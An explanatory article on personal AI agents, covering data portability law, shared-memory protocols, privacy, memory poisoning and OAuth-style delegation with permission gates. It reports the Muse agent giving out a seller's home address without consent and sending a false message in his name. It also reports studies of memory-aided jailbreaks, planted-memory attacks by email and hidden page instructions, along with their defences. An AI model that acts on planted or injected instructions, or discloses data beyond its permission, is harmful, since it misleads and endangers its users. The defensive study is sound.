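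On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, as *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains. The designation brings duties such as risk assessments and independent audits, but not the portability duty, which falls under a separate law, the DMA. Meta, unlike OpenAI, is already a gatekeeper under the DMA, but its duties concern its designated services, and Muse is not automatically one of them.

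For now, the DMA may help Lena more with bringing data into a new agent than with getting it out of her old one. Her new agent could fetch years of her Google searches, while the notes in her old agent stay there. The Commission may change this. According to Pinsent Masons, the Commission made AI an enforcement priority in its review of the DMA and is monitoring access to data.

The United States has no general federal portability right, so users depend on state law. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents obtain the personal information a business holds about them. This includes inferences used to build a profile, which the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that businesses must disclose on request. However, the Act requires a portable format only for information obtained from the consumer. Virginia likewise limits its portability right to data the consumer provided. If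 Lena lived in California, she could therefore see the guess about her late bookings but might have to copy it out herself, much as she would in Europe.

### What the providers' tools transfer

ChatGPT users can download an archive of their conversations and correct or delete outdated memories. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* describes "memory sources", a feature that displays some of the saved memories and past chats behind an answer. This helps Lena check her history, but it shows only part of what went into one answer and doesn't give her the whole memory in a form that another agent can load.

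Import tools became more common in early 2026, when Anthropic and Google added them to their assistants, Claude and Gemini. The user pastes a prompt from the new provider into the old assistant, which writes a summary of what it remembers. The user then pastes that summary into the new assistant. Google also accepts an archive of old chats.

This method needs no cooperation between the companies, and the summary can include inferences that Article 20 leaves out. But it is unreliable, because the old model may omit something important or state a guess as fact, and Lena has no easy way to check its summary against the underlying record. Moving within one company is easier, because a new dot can start with ChatGPT's memory, and this gives users a reason to stay with their current provider.

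### The Human Context Protocol

Some researchers want to keep the user's history outside any one agent, so that users could switch agents without transferring it. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) describes such a design, the Human Context Protocol. It came out of a March workshop that Stanford organized with the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and Amazon Web Services.

The protocol would store preferences, constraints, accessibility needs, communication styles, long-term goals and the background to current projects. Each entry would be human-readable and carry a date, source, category and confidence level. Software would collect possible entries with the user's permission, then merge duplicates, deal with contradictions and keep what the user said separate from what a model inferred.

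Agents would send requests to this store rather than get a copy of it. Each request would include a token showing what the user had allowed. One component would check the token, and another would select the entries needed for the task and remove unrelated details. A log would record who had read or changed what. The user could share a category temporarily or until further notice, and could withdraw the permission.

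Stanford HAI illustrates sharing by role with a boy called Ethan. His school can verify his immunizations, but only licensed health providers can see his full record. In an example of sharing by purpose, a pupil called Alice switches to a new mathematics program, which receives only her mathematics results and learning preferences. Under the same arrangement, Lena's travel agent program could see that she needs a refrigerator in her room, while her clinic's program could see the name of the medicine.

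Earlier projects had similar aims. Solid, started by the web's inventor Tim Berners-Lee, lets people keep their data in personal stores called pods and decide which applications may use them. Stanford HAI attributes its limited adoption to the trouble of hosting a pod, the immature ecosystem around it and the lack of a good way to set permissions in ordinary language. Personal data stores generally also required people to keep adding and updating information, which few people want to do, especially if hardly any services will read it.

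Language models make part of this easier. People already tell chatbots about their lives, so the software can suggest entries from conversations, and a user can say "share my maths grades but not my English ones" without learning a permission system. But models do not solve the commercial problem, which Stanford HAI acknowledges: the platforms best placed to collect rich context also benefit most from keeping it to themselves. A company whose agent already has Lena's history has little reason to read it from a neutral store that its competitors can also use. The protocol's success probably depends more on whether regulators or large customers demand it than on how good the format is.

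Portable memory is still at the research stage. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Personal Portable Memory* describes a follow-on project to develop standards and reference implementations, in which a protocol would connect different systems.

### One record as one target

Putting everything in one record could make theft much worse. At present, a thief would have to break into both Lena's travel account and her clinic's portal to learn about her trips and her health. With a unified record, one break-in could reveal both. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* similarly warns that when an agent connects many services, a weak point in one may expose memory drawn from the others.

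The design addresses this risk partly by never giving an agent the full record. If someone takes over Lena's travel agent program, it should be able to request only travel information, and the log should record its requests. Stanford HAI also recommends running the software that manages the memory on the user's own device where possible. Supporters can add that a cloud-run agent with months of someone's mail and conversations is already a rich target.

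This is a good reply to the objection that portability creates the danger, but the filters don't help if a thief gets the whole store or the user's own login. Separate encryption keys for health, money and travel would limit the damage but make more work for the user. A downloaded export has none of the protocol's protections. If Lena forgets an archive in the downloads folder on the work laptop, she leaves a file that is valuable to a thief and has no permission checks.

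Revocation also has limits. Sataua (2026) reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* that users can turn off memory sharing between dots and ChatGPT, but must request deletion of information the agent has already received. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told her there was "no taking back" data an agent had already seen. The Human Context Protocol would have the same limit, because Lena could block a company's future requests but could not erase data it had already received. Whether a transfer turns out well therefore depends on what the recipient does with the data.

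### When information leaves its setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues in her theory of privacy, called contextual integrity, that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to use the information for treatment and perhaps discuss it with a specialist. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, the doctor breaks those norms, even if the employer does nothing with the information.

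Assessing a flow of information means asking who sends it, who receives it, who it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared, such as confidentiality, consent or a legal duty.

The question about a refrigerator for Lena's medicine appeared on her work laptop, but she had mentioned her condition to the agent privately, to get help with her own affairs. If only she reads the question, the flow is appropriate, since the agent is telling her something about herself. But if the laptop stores the page, or her employer's monitoring software captures the screen, the employer becomes a recipient. Planning a holiday doesn't justify giving an employer health information, so that flow breaks the norms under which she shared it.

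The agent could have asked "Does the room need anything special?" on the laptop, or sent the detailed question to Lena's phone. It should still tell the hotel that she needs a refrigerator, but the hotel doesn't need her diagnosis. A rule against ever sharing health data would have left her without somewhere to keep her medicine.

Contextual integrity is harder to apply where norms are unsettled. Friends might disagree about whether an agent may use something from a private chat to choose a birthday present. An agent is also unusual because it works in all the settings that people otherwise keep apart. New America points out that European law requires companies to use data for specific, defined purposes, while agents combine data from different sources to meet whatever need comes up. Nissenbaum's questions don't resolve this conflict, but they are more useful to an agent than a list of secret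 facts, because the same fact can be appropriate in one message and harmful in another.

### A buyer at the door

Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, put his computer keyboard up for sale on Facebook Marketplace in September and let Muse handle the listing as an experiment. Muse agreed on a price with a buyer and gave him Robb's home address. Sataua writes that Robb knew nothing about it.

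Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarizes Guardian reporting, gives the side of the buyer, identified as Usman. He arrived with his wife and daughter and sent a message to say he was there. The reply was "yep I'm here!", but nobody came out. He left after 20 minutes and an hour later received an apology saying the seller had been "tied up". He thought he had been writing to Robb throughout, but Robb's own first message didn't reach him until a day later. The two eventually made amends, and Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong.

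It is unclear whether Muse broke a rule. Robb says he entered his address as the pickup location but never allowed Muse to share it with buyers. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reported that Meta was investigating and that it was unclear whether the agent had exceeded its permissions. Bot Mutiny quotes Muse's later statement, "I never asked for consent." That is weak evidence, since a model can produce a plausible confession without a reliable record of why it acted.

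Contextual integrity explains the problem more clearly than permission does. Sellers on Marketplace regularly give buyers a pickup address, so the type of information and the recipient were both normal. But a seller normally agrees to the visit first and knows when to expect it, and Muse sent the address without meeting that condition. The false message that Robb was at home made things worse, and no privacy setting for the address would have prevented that message.

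The case also shows why instructions to be discreet are not enough. The copy of Muse's instructions that Liu and colleagues read includes one to use only the information a task needs. The copy dates from October and its origin is unverified, so Muse may not have had that instruction in September. Even if it did, the task needed a pickup address, so the instruction would have allowed the agent to share it. A better safeguard would be to require separate approval before the agent gives out a home address, as Muse does before it pays with a stored card.

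### Memories that turn up in the wrong place

Agents can misuse a true memory simply because of how they search for it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, studied this problem. In a typical system, a small model turns each memory into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and does the same with the user's request. Texts on similar subjects get similar embeddings. The agent scores each memory by cosine similarity:

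similarity = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

Here q is the embedding of the request and m is the embedding of the memory. The score is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The agent then gives the model the memories with the highest scores.

The score measures how closely a memory relates to the task, not whether it is appropriate to use. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a private medical memory that the system retrieves for a work email because the two texts use similar words. Lena's agent might do this if she asked it to tell her manager why she needs to leave early on Friday.

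The researchers tested three memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0 and MemOS) and the open-source agent OpenClaw. They checked whether memories leaked into unrelated tasks and whether the agent became more inclined to agree with the user's beliefs. They also measured "tool-call drift", in which a personal trait changes how the agent uses its tools. For example, a note that someone is impatient might lead an agent to skip a safety check at work. Such drift occurred in an average of 5.1% of cases without memory and in more than half with it.

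Memory also made it easier for a user to get around a model's safety rules by first telling the agent an innocent-sounding story about themselves. The average success rate of such attempts rose from 3.1% without memory to around 20% with it.

Their defence, MemGate, is a small neural network between the memory search and the main model. It compares each retrieved memory with the current request and weakens the parts that do not fit, leaving the request unchanged. It takes up 35.1 megabytes and requires no changes to the main model or the stored memories. The following results are for OpenClaw with GPT-4o-mini.

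| Measure | Without MemGate | With MemGate |
|---|---|---|
| Memories leaking into unrelated tasks | 27.0% | 3.5% |
| Attempts to bypass safety rules that succeeded | 16.8% | 4.4% |
| Score for useful recall (LoCoMo benchmark) | 38.9 | 40.8 |

The last row matters because an agent could avoid every leak by remembering nothing. MemGate reduced the failures without making the memory less useful. GPT-4o-mini is an old and fairly small model, but Zhang and colleagues report that the improvements carried over to Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The percentages come from benchmarks that test for these failures, so they don't predict how often Muse or a dot would leak something on an ordinary day. A general filter also can't account for Lena's own arrangements. For example, she may have told one manager about her condition and not another.

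### Memories that someone else planted

Other memories are false from the start because an outsider put them there. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested agents that read incoming mail, manage a calendar and save what they learn. The attacker could not open the memory or talk to the agent directly, and could only send the user an ordinary-looking message with misleading content, such as a false claim that a colleague had a new email address. Later the user made a normal request, and the researchers checked whether the agent acted on the false memory.

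They tried this on five agents with four language models. The agents stored the planted content about 98% of the time and acted on it later about 60% of the time, on average. The first figure is not very surprising, because such agents tend to save every interaction. The second is more worrying, because the harmful action can come long after the message, when the user has no reason to connect the two. Asking Lena for approval may not help either, since the agent will show her a familiar name beside an address she doesn't check.

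Torres and colleagues also tested a defence that combines a policy on what the agent may save, with three levels of strictness, and an optional check that removes memories containing hidden instructions when the agent retrieves them. They report that the defence dramatically reduced the attack's success while only slightly reducing the agent's usefulness. The agents were research systems, so the rates may not apply to commercial products with other protections, but any agent that learns from its user's mail is also learning from what other people write to that user.

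Changing providers can pass planted information on to a new agent. If Lena exports her history, the false address goes with it, and the Working Party's guidelines place no specific duty on the old company to check the quality of the data before sending them. The new agent receives the address in a file from Lena herself, which makes it look more trustworthy than it did in a stranger's email.

### Who wrote a line, when, and how sure

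Provenance is a record of where information came from. For an agent's memory, it should include who or what wrote each line, when, on what evidence and with how much confidence. For example, a line might say that Lena's hotel has new bank details. If the record shows that Lena confirmed them yesterday by phone, the agent can reasonably use them. If they came from an email by an unknown sender, the agent should ask her before paying anything. Without provenance, the agent can't tell these two cases apart.

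Dates matter because facts about a user can stop being true. An agent shouldn't choose Lena's hotels now based on her preference for cheap ones as a student. Dates also make some errors easy to find. In Stanford HAI's March 2026 report, Ethan's sample record was last updated on 2 February 2026 but lists a flu vaccination on 12 October 2026. The profile is invented, but software could catch the same error in a real one by comparing the two dates.

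A record of confidence would help with the weakness that Liu and colleagues acknowledge in nanoMuse, where a strong model may treat a weak one's guess as fact, though a model's estimate of its own confidence may also be wrong. The copy of Muse's instructions suggests that Muse already does some of this. The instructions tell the agent to search its memory before answering questions about past work or people, and they mention a tool that explains where a memory came from and what it replaced.

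Provenance also makes the legal categories easier to apply. A company that has labelled its lines as provided, observed or inferred can respond to an Article 20 request without guessing, and Lena can choose which inferences to take with her. If she deletes a conversation, the program can find the notes that came from it.

The program surrounding the model should write the labels, because it can detect whether a text came from Lena's keyboard or her inbox. If the model wrote them, a deceptive email could cause it to record that Lena said something she never said. When a model combines several notes into one, the new note should keep the label of the least reliable source. Otherwise, a stranger's claim could be stored as a fact about Lena after a single merge.

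Importing creates a similar risk. When Lena pastes her old agent's summary into a new agent, she has provided the text in the legal sense, but she didn't write it and may not have read it closely. The new agent should mark the text as imported and treat it more cautiously than what she says directly. The old provider could also digitally sign each line together with its label, so that the new agent can detect changes. If Lena then corrects a line, the signature will no longer match, and the agent can ask her to confirm the correction and record it as her own statement.

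## How permission is passed to software

A new agent that has Lena's whole history still cannot read her calendar until the company that runs it accepts the agent's requests. The agent needs a credential for this, and the simplest one for Lena to hand over is her password.

### Handing over the password

An agent with Lena's calendar password can do anything she can in the account. It can delete her appointments as well as read them, and it may be able to change the password and lock her out. If the same login opens her mail, the agent can read that too.

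*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes further problems with giving a program a password. The program has to store the password for later use, typically as readable text. Lena cannot limit the program's access to a few weeks or to part of her account. If she has given the password to three programs and no longer trusts one, she has to change the password, which also shuts out the other two. A break-in at any of the three exposes everything the password protects.

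A password also works for whoever has it. The calendar company can't tell whether Lena typed it, her agent filled it in or a thief copied it from the agent's storage, and the company will keep accepting it until she changes it. A second check, such as a code sent to her phone, would stop some thieves, but it would also stop her agent from signing in while she is asleep and can't enter the code.

### OAuth and Lena's calendar

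"The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework" (Hardt), a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines the usual way to give a program access to an account without giving it the password. When Lena connects her agent to her calendar, she signs in only with the calendar company, which issues the agent a separate credential with fewer rights than hers.

In OAuth's vocabulary, Lena is the resource owner and her agent is the client. A resource server holds her appointments, and an authorization server checks who she is and issues tokens. The calendar company may run both servers. The process goes as follows:

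1. The agent sends Lena's browser to a page on the authorization server. The request includes the agent's identifier and the scope it wants, for example "calendar.read".
2. Lena signs in on the calendar company's own page. A consent screen shows her which program is asking and what it wants to do, and she agrees.
3. The authorization server sends her browser back to the agent with an authorization code, which works once and only for a short time.
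4. The agent sends this code directly to the authorization server and receives an access token, usually with a refresh token.
5. The agent attaches the access token to each request for appointments. The resource server checks that the token is genuine, current and broad enough, and returns the data.
6. When the access token expires, perhaps after an hour, the agent uses the refresh token to get another.

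Exchanging a code for the access token keeps the token out of the browser, where other software might read it. A safeguard called PKCE protects the code too. The agent generates a secret at the start and sends only a scrambled version, then sends the original when it redeems the code. Someone who intercepts the code can't use it without the secret.

Expiry limits what a thief can do with a stolen access token, but it does not end Lena's permission. Her agent can use a refresh token to renew its access each night without asking her again, which makes the refresh token more valuable than the access token. The agent sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, and the tokens it gets in return cannot have a broader scope. A personal agent could hardly work without this kind of renewal, but by the time it does something surprising, Lena may have forgotten that she saw a consent screen.

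Lena's choice also depends on which scopes the company has defined. If the only reading permission covers the whole calendar, she can't share her free weeks without also sharing her clinic appointments. The agent's maker can promise to ignore the appointments, but the token still gives the agent access to them.

The name on a consent screen may not show who runs the program. South (2025) criticizes dynamic client registration in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains sign-in standards. This practice lets a program register itself with an authorization server and receive an identifier immediately. It suits the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, because any agent may need to connect to any tool. But South warns that nobody has to link the identifier to a real developer or company. Lena could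 see a familiar company's name on the screen without any assurance that the company runs the program.

### Acting as Lena or for Lena

The calendar company may know that it issued a token to an agent and still treat each request as if Lena had made it. The IETF standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the agent presents a credential that identifies only Lena, so the service cannot tell the agent from her. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the service can see that it is acting for her. Either kind of access can be limited in scope or duration, so impersonation doesn't necessarily give an agent much power.

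According to South, services often log an agent's request exactly as they would log the user's own. If Lena's agent deleted an appointment from her calendar, such a log would show that Lena deleted it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, give the example of Charlie, whose research agent downloads hundreds of papers through his subscription to a database. The database company mistakes this for an attack and locks the account, so Charlie and the agent both lose access. If the company could recognize the agent, it could slow down the agent without locking Charlie out.

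An agent acting in a user's signed-in browser session is the clearest case of impersonation, and Muse and dots do much of their work in browsers. South points out that browser agents bypass the controls that services place on their APIs, the interfaces meant for programs. A read-only scope doesn't stop an agent from clicking "delete" on a page where Lena is signed in. Better OAuth tokens will therefore help only with services that her agent reaches through an API.

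#### A token that names both

Token exchange is one way to get a credential for delegation. A program sends the authorization server a token that represents Lena and another that represents the program itself. The server can then issue a new token that identifies both, although it is free to refuse. A token for Lena's calendar might contain the following:

```
{
  "iss": "calendar-login",
  "aud": "calendar",
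  "sub": "lena",
  "scope": "calendar.read",
  "exp": 1796637600,
  "act": {
    "sub": "lenas-travel-agent"
  }
}
```

The first two lines identify the server that issued the token and the service that should accept it. "Sub", for subject, is the person whose rights are in use. "Exp" is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:00 UTC on Monday, 7 December 2026. The "act" entry, short for actor, identifies the program using Lena's rights. Without it, the token would describe only Lena. The issuer normally signs the whole text, so the agent can't change "read" to "write" without detection.

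If the travel agent passes part of the job to a flight-search program, the next token can list that program as the current actor, with the travel agent nested inside it as an earlier one, so the token records who passed the job to whom. Jones and colleagues require services to base their decisions only on the token's main entries and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. South also wants the last service in a chain to be able to verify the whole path back to the user. This stricter requirement seems right for payments, because a hotel that trusts the flight-search program has no reason to trust whoever gave that program the job.

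#### The draft for AI agents

Token exchange happens between servers, with no step in which Lena agrees to a particular agent. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath, 2025) proposed adding one. In the first version of this draft, from May 2025, the app that hosts the agent adds a "requested_agent" parameter to its request. The consent screen should then show the app, the agent and the scopes. After Lena agrees, the authorization server issues a code that is valid only for that combination of user, app and agent. To redeem it, the app must also present an agent token, a separate credential that proves which agent is involved. The resulting access token identifies all three parties.

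Identifying the app and the agent separately would be useful for products like dots. Lena could let her travel dot read her calendar but refuse the same access to another dot in the same ChatGPT account. With ordinary OAuth, the calendar company may see that a request comes from ChatGPT but not which dot sent it.

The draft assumes that the agent already has an agent token and does not explain how to get one, so the reliability of the agent's proof of identity depends on a process outside the draft. The draft's purpose is to obtain explicit consent, but under its processing rules the authorization server "may" display a consent screen and is not required to. This version of the draft expired in November 2025.

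### Why a token may not work on a second device

Suppose Lena copies her agent's folder from her phone to her laptop, and the folder contains an access token. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them, so the laptop's agent could use the copied token immediately.

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (RFC 9449; Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) standardized a way to prevent this. The agent on the phone creates a pair of matching cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key, which it uses to sign messages, and shares the public key, which others use to check the signatures. When the agent requests a token, it includes a signed proof, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key.

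From then on, the agent must sign a new proof for every request. The proof covers the type of request, the address it goes to, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the access token. The calendar company checks that the signature matches the key tied to the token. The laptop's agent has the token but can't produce the signature, so the company rejects its request.

This works only if the private key stays on the phone. Many devices can store a key so that programs can use it but not read or export it. If the agent keeps its key in an ordinary file beside the token, Lena will copy both, and the laptop will be able to sign as well. The laptop's agent should instead go through the consent screen itself and receive its own token with its own key. This takes Lena a minute and gives her two credentials she can cancel separately. She doesn't need to do any of this if the agent runs in the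 cloud.

Tying a token to a key protects much better against theft than against misuse inside the client. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that malicious code running there can use the key to sign its own requests. The code can also prepare proofs with future dates and send them elsewhere for later use, unless the service requires each proof to include a fresh, unpredictable value. They think the only feasible defence against misuse within the client is probably to keep such code out.

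### What the standards handle and what they lack

South considers existing standards adequate when an agent's user is present and the agent works within one trust domain, where a single organization is responsible for identifying everyone. In a typical case, an employee asks an assistant to look something up in the company's customer records. The company's sign-in system identifies the employee, its administrators decide what the assistant may open, and the employee is there to answer questions. South says existing standards also work for consumers who reach their own services through an AI tool, so Lena's agent should have little difficulty with her calendar on Sunday evening.

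Her trip soon goes beyond this, because the agent works while she is asleep and deals with an airline, a hotel and a bank, each with its own sign-in system. South lists several problems that arise in these conditions.

One question is how an agent can get permission from a user who isn't there. The Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) standard covers part of this. The agent asks the authorization server for permission, the server sends a request to Lena's phone, and the agent carries on with other work until she answers. The request can include a short message about what the agent wants to do. The agent can check for an answer at intervals, or the server can either notify the agent when the result is ready or send it the result directly. This would suit Lena's hotel payment at noon if the company whose permission she needs supports the standard.

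Passing work between agents is harder. A travel agent program with access to Lena's calendar and €300 should be able to give a flight-search program her free dates and no money. South calls this scope attenuation, meaning that permissions get narrower at each step. The travel agent program can use token exchange to request a narrower token, which keeps control in one place but requires a call to the authorization server each time. It could instead use a macaroon or a biscuit, which are tokens that let the holder add a restriction, such as "flights only, until 6 p.m.", without contacting anyone. The next holder can't remove the restriction. But if Lena later changes her mind, no server has a list of the restricted copies, so nobody can recall them. South suggests limiting such tokens to a fixed number of uses to limit the damage these copies can do.

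An agent that works for several people may reveal one person's private data to the others. South describes a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a group chat. The agent can open salary data because the officer can, and it may repeat that data to colleagues who aren't allowed to see it. OAuth was designed for one person's permissions, and South knows of no popular protocol for shared agents. A dot that works in a Slack channel runs the same risk whenever it uses one member's accounts to answer another member.

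The cross-domain problem seems less severe for Lena than for companies, because she can approve her agent separately with the airline and the bank, and neither has to trust the other. The problem becomes serious if one of them has to rely on an approval she gave elsewhere, or if her agent delegates to another person's agent.

#### Where the drafts stand

The IETF group that maintains OAuth updated its charter, *Web Authorization Protocol*, on 4 June 2026. The group's work now includes new mechanisms for automated agents that act for users, including agents that operate across several organizations. So far this work has produced more descriptions of the problem than finished solutions. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and drafts lapse after six months unless someone renews them, so a draft shows only that its authors want it.

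*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) has gone the furthest of these proposals. It applies existing standards to agents and defines no new protocol. Its authors include employees of OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta. Another IETF working group, which deals with the identity of software services, adopted the draft and had replaced it with its own version by 9 September.

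Other drafts address narrower points. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that the "act" entry exists but standards still lack a consistent way to use it across different kinds of token. In *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, Reece (2026) makes much the same complaint as South about long chains of delegation between organizations. In *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who work at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, try to combine several extensions, including one that records evidence of the user's consent.

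The OAuth group is also developing a way to connect business applications through an identity provider they share within an enterprise (IETF, 2026). An employer could use it to control which services a work agent reaches. It does little for Lena's private agent, which has no employer's identity provider to rely on.

A calendar company can already issue tokens that distinguish Lena from her agent. But there is no agreed way for the company to learn which agent is asking and to get Lena's consent for that agent, so each company has to invent its own method or go without.

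### Permission gates inside the agent

OAuth lets the calendar company limit what an agent can do with Lena's calendar, but the company can't know what she told the agent on Sunday. A permission gate in the agent's own system can apply rules that outside services don't have, such as a spending limit for one trip.

#### Muse's Sentinel

In Muse, Sentinel checks actions on connected accounts and everything that leaves the virtual machine. Liu and colleagues quote Meta's description: "Muse proposes actions, but only Sentinel can grant permission."

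Sentinel's first protection concerns credentials. The agent never receives the real token for Lena's mailbox. Its requests carry a surrogate token that is useless elsewhere. If Sentinel approves a request, the system replaces the surrogate with the real token just before the request leaves the network. A prompt injection that causes Muse to publish its credentials would therefore expose only surrogates.

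The second protection tracks which processes have read the user's private data. The agent runs each tool as a process, a running program that the operating system can monitor. Every process starts clean and becomes tainted when it reads that data. A request can go through without a prompt only if it comes from a clean process and falls within a narrow policy. A process that looks up the weather in Lisbon may finish without prompting Lena. If the process has already read her mail, Sentinel prompts her, because the address in the weather request could hide a line of that mail.

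A personal agent has to read something private before doing almost anything useful, so strict tracking would mean asking the user for permission very often. Muse asks less often by accepting grants that last for a session, a task or longer, but each of these also lets some tainted requests through without the user seeing them. For example, if Lena always allows messages to her hotel, the tracking won't stop the agent from telling the hotel too much.

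Sentinel sends its questions directly to the user's app instead of through the conversation, which makes it harder for a misled agent to reword them. A separate checkout detector requires approval of the exact amount before the agent can use a stored card. In the browser, Muse works from a simplified outline of each page, like the one a screen reader uses, and must pause while the system fills in a password.

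Mathrubhumi (2026) described Sentinel as a second agent that monitors the first, and reported that prelaunch tests found that prompt injections occasionally got past Muse's guardrails. If Sentinel were a language model, an injection that got past those guardrails might get past Sentinel too. Liu and colleagues interpret Meta's documents differently, classing Sentinel among the fixed limits that apply even after an injection has succeeded against the model. Their reading fits the details better, since replacing a token and marking a process as tainted don't require a model.

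#### nanoMuse's order of checks

The gate in nanoMuse is also called Sentinel. It applies its checks to each proposed action in a fixed order:

1. Has the user ruled out this tool altogether?
2. Do any of the user's own rules apply?
3. Is the action on the list of things to allow always, or on the list of things to ask about always?
4. Has the conversation read private data? If so, the gate asks before sending data anywhere that is not on the allow list.
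5. How risky is the tool, given how cautious the user has told the agent to be?
6. Does the action call for a warning, for example because it would delete files or contains words like "confirm payment"?

The fourth check can require nanoMuse to ask before taking an action that would otherwise be allowed, but it can't remove a requirement to ask. No list or setting can switch off the sixth check's warnings, and permission for an action with a warning covers only one occasion. Lena therefore can't tell nanoMuse to approve all her payments from now on. For a safer action, she can give permission for one occasion, for a conversation, or permanently for a particular recipient, site, folder, device or app.

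The gate is less reliable when the agent operates a phone by tapping the screen, because fixed rules can't interpret a picture. nanoMuse has the model write a sentence about what it is about to press, and the gate checks the sentence for words such as "send" or "transfer". A deceived model might describe the button wrongly, so on Android the gate also checks the label that the app provides for that spot on the screen and applies the stricter result. Liu and colleagues concede that neither check helps if the button is an unlabelled icon, in which case the person watching has to notice the mistake.

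Each device runs its own permission check on jobs it receives from the others, so the least protected device's rules don't apply to all of them. However, Lena may have to answer the same question twice.

#### A gate within reach of the agent

Both gates can stop an agent that has merely been misled. If a hotel's web page causes the model to try to forward Lena's mail, the model still has to propose the action, and it cannot change the rules at either gate.

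The difference appears when an attacker runs their own program with the agent's rights, for example through a malicious add-on. Because nanoMuse's gate and credentials share the agent's trust domain, the program can bypass the gate, read the mailbox token from storage and contact the mail company directly. The company will see a valid token. The request never goes through the six checks, so their order doesn't matter.

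In Muse, the same program would be inside the container, where it would find only surrogate tokens. Its requests would still have to pass through Sentinel to reach the mail company. To get further, the attacker would also have to break out of the container. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this substantial advantage by calling their gate a policy boundary and Muse's a privilege boundary.

An outside gate still can't prevent all harm. The attacker's program could use any standing grant Lena has given the agent, much as malicious code can use a DPoP key it can't steal. If she allows the agent to write to her colleagues without asking her first, the program can write to them too.

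South recommends a similar separation for companies. A gateway intercepts each request from an agent, and a separate service decides whether to allow it. The agent's developers then can't loosen the rules by accident, and the company can change them in one place.

### Four limits on one action

Whether an agent can do something on a given device depends on limits set by different people. The following formula is the author's own way of combining them and does not come from any standard:

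effective permission = user's rights ∩ grant ∩ device policy ∩ service policy

Each term is a set of actions. The user's rights are what Lena herself may do with the account. The grant is what she has allowed the agent to do, the device policy is what the device's owner or administrator permits on it, and the service policy is what the company running the service accepts from agents. The symbol ∩ means intersection, so the agent may perform only the actions that belong to all four sets.

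Suppose Lena lets her agent spend up to €300 on travel. Her card has €1,200 available, and the booking site accepts up to €500 from an agent. Her phone has no rule about payments, but her employer bars software agents from making any payments on its laptops. When the limits are amounts of money, their intersection is the smallest amount.

| Limit | Set by | On the phone | On the work laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
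| User's rights | Lena's bank | €1,200 | €1,200 |
| Grant | Lena | €300 | €300 |
| Device policy | The device's owner | No limit | €0 |
| Service policy | The booking site | €500 | €500 |
| Effective permission | | €300 | €0 |

Lena's agent can book a €280 room from her phone but not a €320 one. It can't book either from the laptop, because her employer has set the limit there to zero. Raising her grant to €1,000 wouldn't change that. The grant has no effect on the laptop, but it hasn't been cancelled, so it works again as soon as she switches to her phone.

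Whether the employer's rule applies depends on where an action takes place. If the agent runs on the laptop or operates the laptop's browser, the rule applies directly. If the agent runs in the cloud and Lena only types "book it" into a window on the laptop, the provider's computer sends the payment, and the employer's software may have nothing to block except the window. An employer that wants to prevent such payments has to bar the agent's website or app as well as payments.

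The agent also has to track what it has spent. After a €180 train ticket, only €120 of the €300 grant remains, which is not enough for the €280 room. If agents on two devices don't share a record of spending, each could spend the full €300.

The four limits also differ in who enforces them. Lena's bank will refuse a payment above €1,200 whatever the agent does. The €300 limit is weaker. Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary OAuth scope either grants a permission or doesn't, and can't express a spending limit or a time of day. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program request something as specific as one payment of a stated amount, but only if the service supports it. Otherwise, only the agent's permission gate enforces the limit. If the gate fails, the site will accept a €450 booking with no indication that it exceeds her limit.

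Device policy has a similar weakness. OAuth controls access over a network, but it doesn't control which files a program may open on a laptop. Chen and colleagues describe Diana, who asks her agent to clear out her downloads folder. The agent needs permission to delete files in that folder only, but there is no standard way to turn her request into such a narrow permission. Developers often avoid the problem by installing the agent with all of the user's rights. The device policy then permits nearly everything, which leaves the other three limits in the formula to restrict the agent.

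For an agent that serves several people, the first term should include only the rights they all share. In the group chat, the financial officer's agent could then discuss only what everyone there may see. That would keep the salaries private, but the agent would become less useful with each person who joined.

### Permission without proof of intent

An action can be within all four limits and still not be what Lena wanted. Suppose a hotel's page contains a hidden instruction to choose the non-refundable rate, and her agent follows it. The room costs €280, the phone allows payments, the token is valid and the site accepts agents. But the token shows only that Lena let the agent book travel, not that she wanted this room on these terms.

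Chen and colleagues distinguish between "grant-layer authority", what an agent is allowed to do in general, and "execution-layer evidence", proof that the user approved one particular action. In their example, Alice asks her assistant on Monday to plan a picnic for Saturday. On Tuesday it asks for permission to book a park and change her calendar. By then Alice may not connect the request with the picnic or be able to tell it from a scam. She wants to know which park it is and whether there is a fee, but she can only agree or refuse. A token that lets the assistant book parks wouldn't show afterwards whether she had agreed to pay $25 for that one.

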